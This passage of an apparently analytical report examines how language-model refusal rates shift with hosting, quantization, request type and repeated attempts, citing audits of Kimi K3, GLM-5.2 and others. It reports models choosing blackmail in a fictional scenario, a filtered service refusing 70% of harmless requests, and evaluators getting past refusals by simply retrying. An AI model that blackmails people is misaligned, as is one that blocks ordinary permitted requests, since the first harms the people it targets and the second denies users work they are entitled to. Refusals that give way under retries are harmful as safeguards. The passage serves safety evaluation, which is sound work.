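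The overall rate can also stay stable while many individual results change. Mistral-7B refused 114 of the 320 requests with a 16-bit cache and 107 with a 4-bit one. But with the 4-bit cache it complied with 23 of the 114 requests it had refused before, and refused 16 that it had answered. Kaya saw the same with 8-bit weights, where the judged result changed for 3% to 10% of prompts with a filled-in start although the overall rate stayed almost the same. If a host's copy answers one harmful request that the original refuses, that isn't evidence of weaker safeguards, so an evaluator has to compare rates over many prompts.

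Studies of refusals on commercial hosts are rarer. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot AI's service, which had a filter, with the official weights hosted by Together without one.

| Measure | Moonshot's service | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Chose blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |

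On these figures, Moonshot's service was safer but nearly useless for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Agarwal attributes the 70% to the filter because most of the harmless requests got an empty reply. That is plausible, although overloaded hosts can also return empty replies. Either the filter or reasoning could explain the gap in the blackmail results, since K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together's. Testing Together's copy with reasoning turned on would have separated the two. One person did the audit, and the refusal figures in its appendix don't match those in the main text.

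All these changes matter to a company that builds a product on a hosted or quantized model, because the refusal rate in the developer's report may not apply to its copy. They matter less for assessing how the weights could be misused, since a determined user can remove the refusals. CAISI tried to get around refusals only through prompts, so it describes its safeguard results for open models as a lower bound on misuse.

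The type of request can matter as much as the deployment. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests. When CAISI had it work as an agent on ten exploit-development tasks, it never refused, even though each task could run for up to 300 turns. The number of attempts also matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. If a model refuses a request half the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 97% chance that it will comply at least once in five attempts.

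### Safeguards off and no safeguards to switch off

Closed models have two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse, and it also runs system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests before or after the model sees them. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left the trained refusals in place for every model but changed the second layer depending on the test:

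| Test | Closed US models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | System-level safeguards off | No safeguards added |
| Safeguards and security | System-level safeguards on, as the public gets them | No safeguards added |

The capability tests are fair for ranking the models' skills, since no model has a filter, but the open and closed models' scores mean different things in practice. The open model's score reflects what anyone able to run the weights can already get from it, while the closed model's score reflects what it could do if its filters failed, or for users whom the developer exempts from them.

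On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with its system-level safeguards off, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If the public version of GPT-5.5 blocked four fifths of these tasks before making any progress on them, and the blocked tasks were as hard as the rest, it would score about 8%, and GLM-5.2 would be more useful to an attacker. Similarly, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the strongest US models in the simulated network attack. That is the gap in skill, but the gap in what criminals can use today may be smaller or even reversed.

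For that question, an assessor should test the closed model with its safeguards on and try hard to get around them. The open model should run on the best deployment the actor could afford, with its refusals removed. CAISI did not remove refusals from any model. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because the model never refused such tasks, but it could matter for biology, where GLM-5.2 did refuse some requests.

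A developer can weaken a model's dangerous skills before publishing its weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, and planned to release the weights by 4 November 2026. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Unlike a filter, this reduction is part of the weights, so it carries over to any deployment that uses them unchanged. Nobody had independently verified the scores when Moonshot announced them, and K3.1 Pro still did better than K3. Someone with the right data could also train some of the missing skill back in. An assessor would have to try this on an internal copy to find out how much, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
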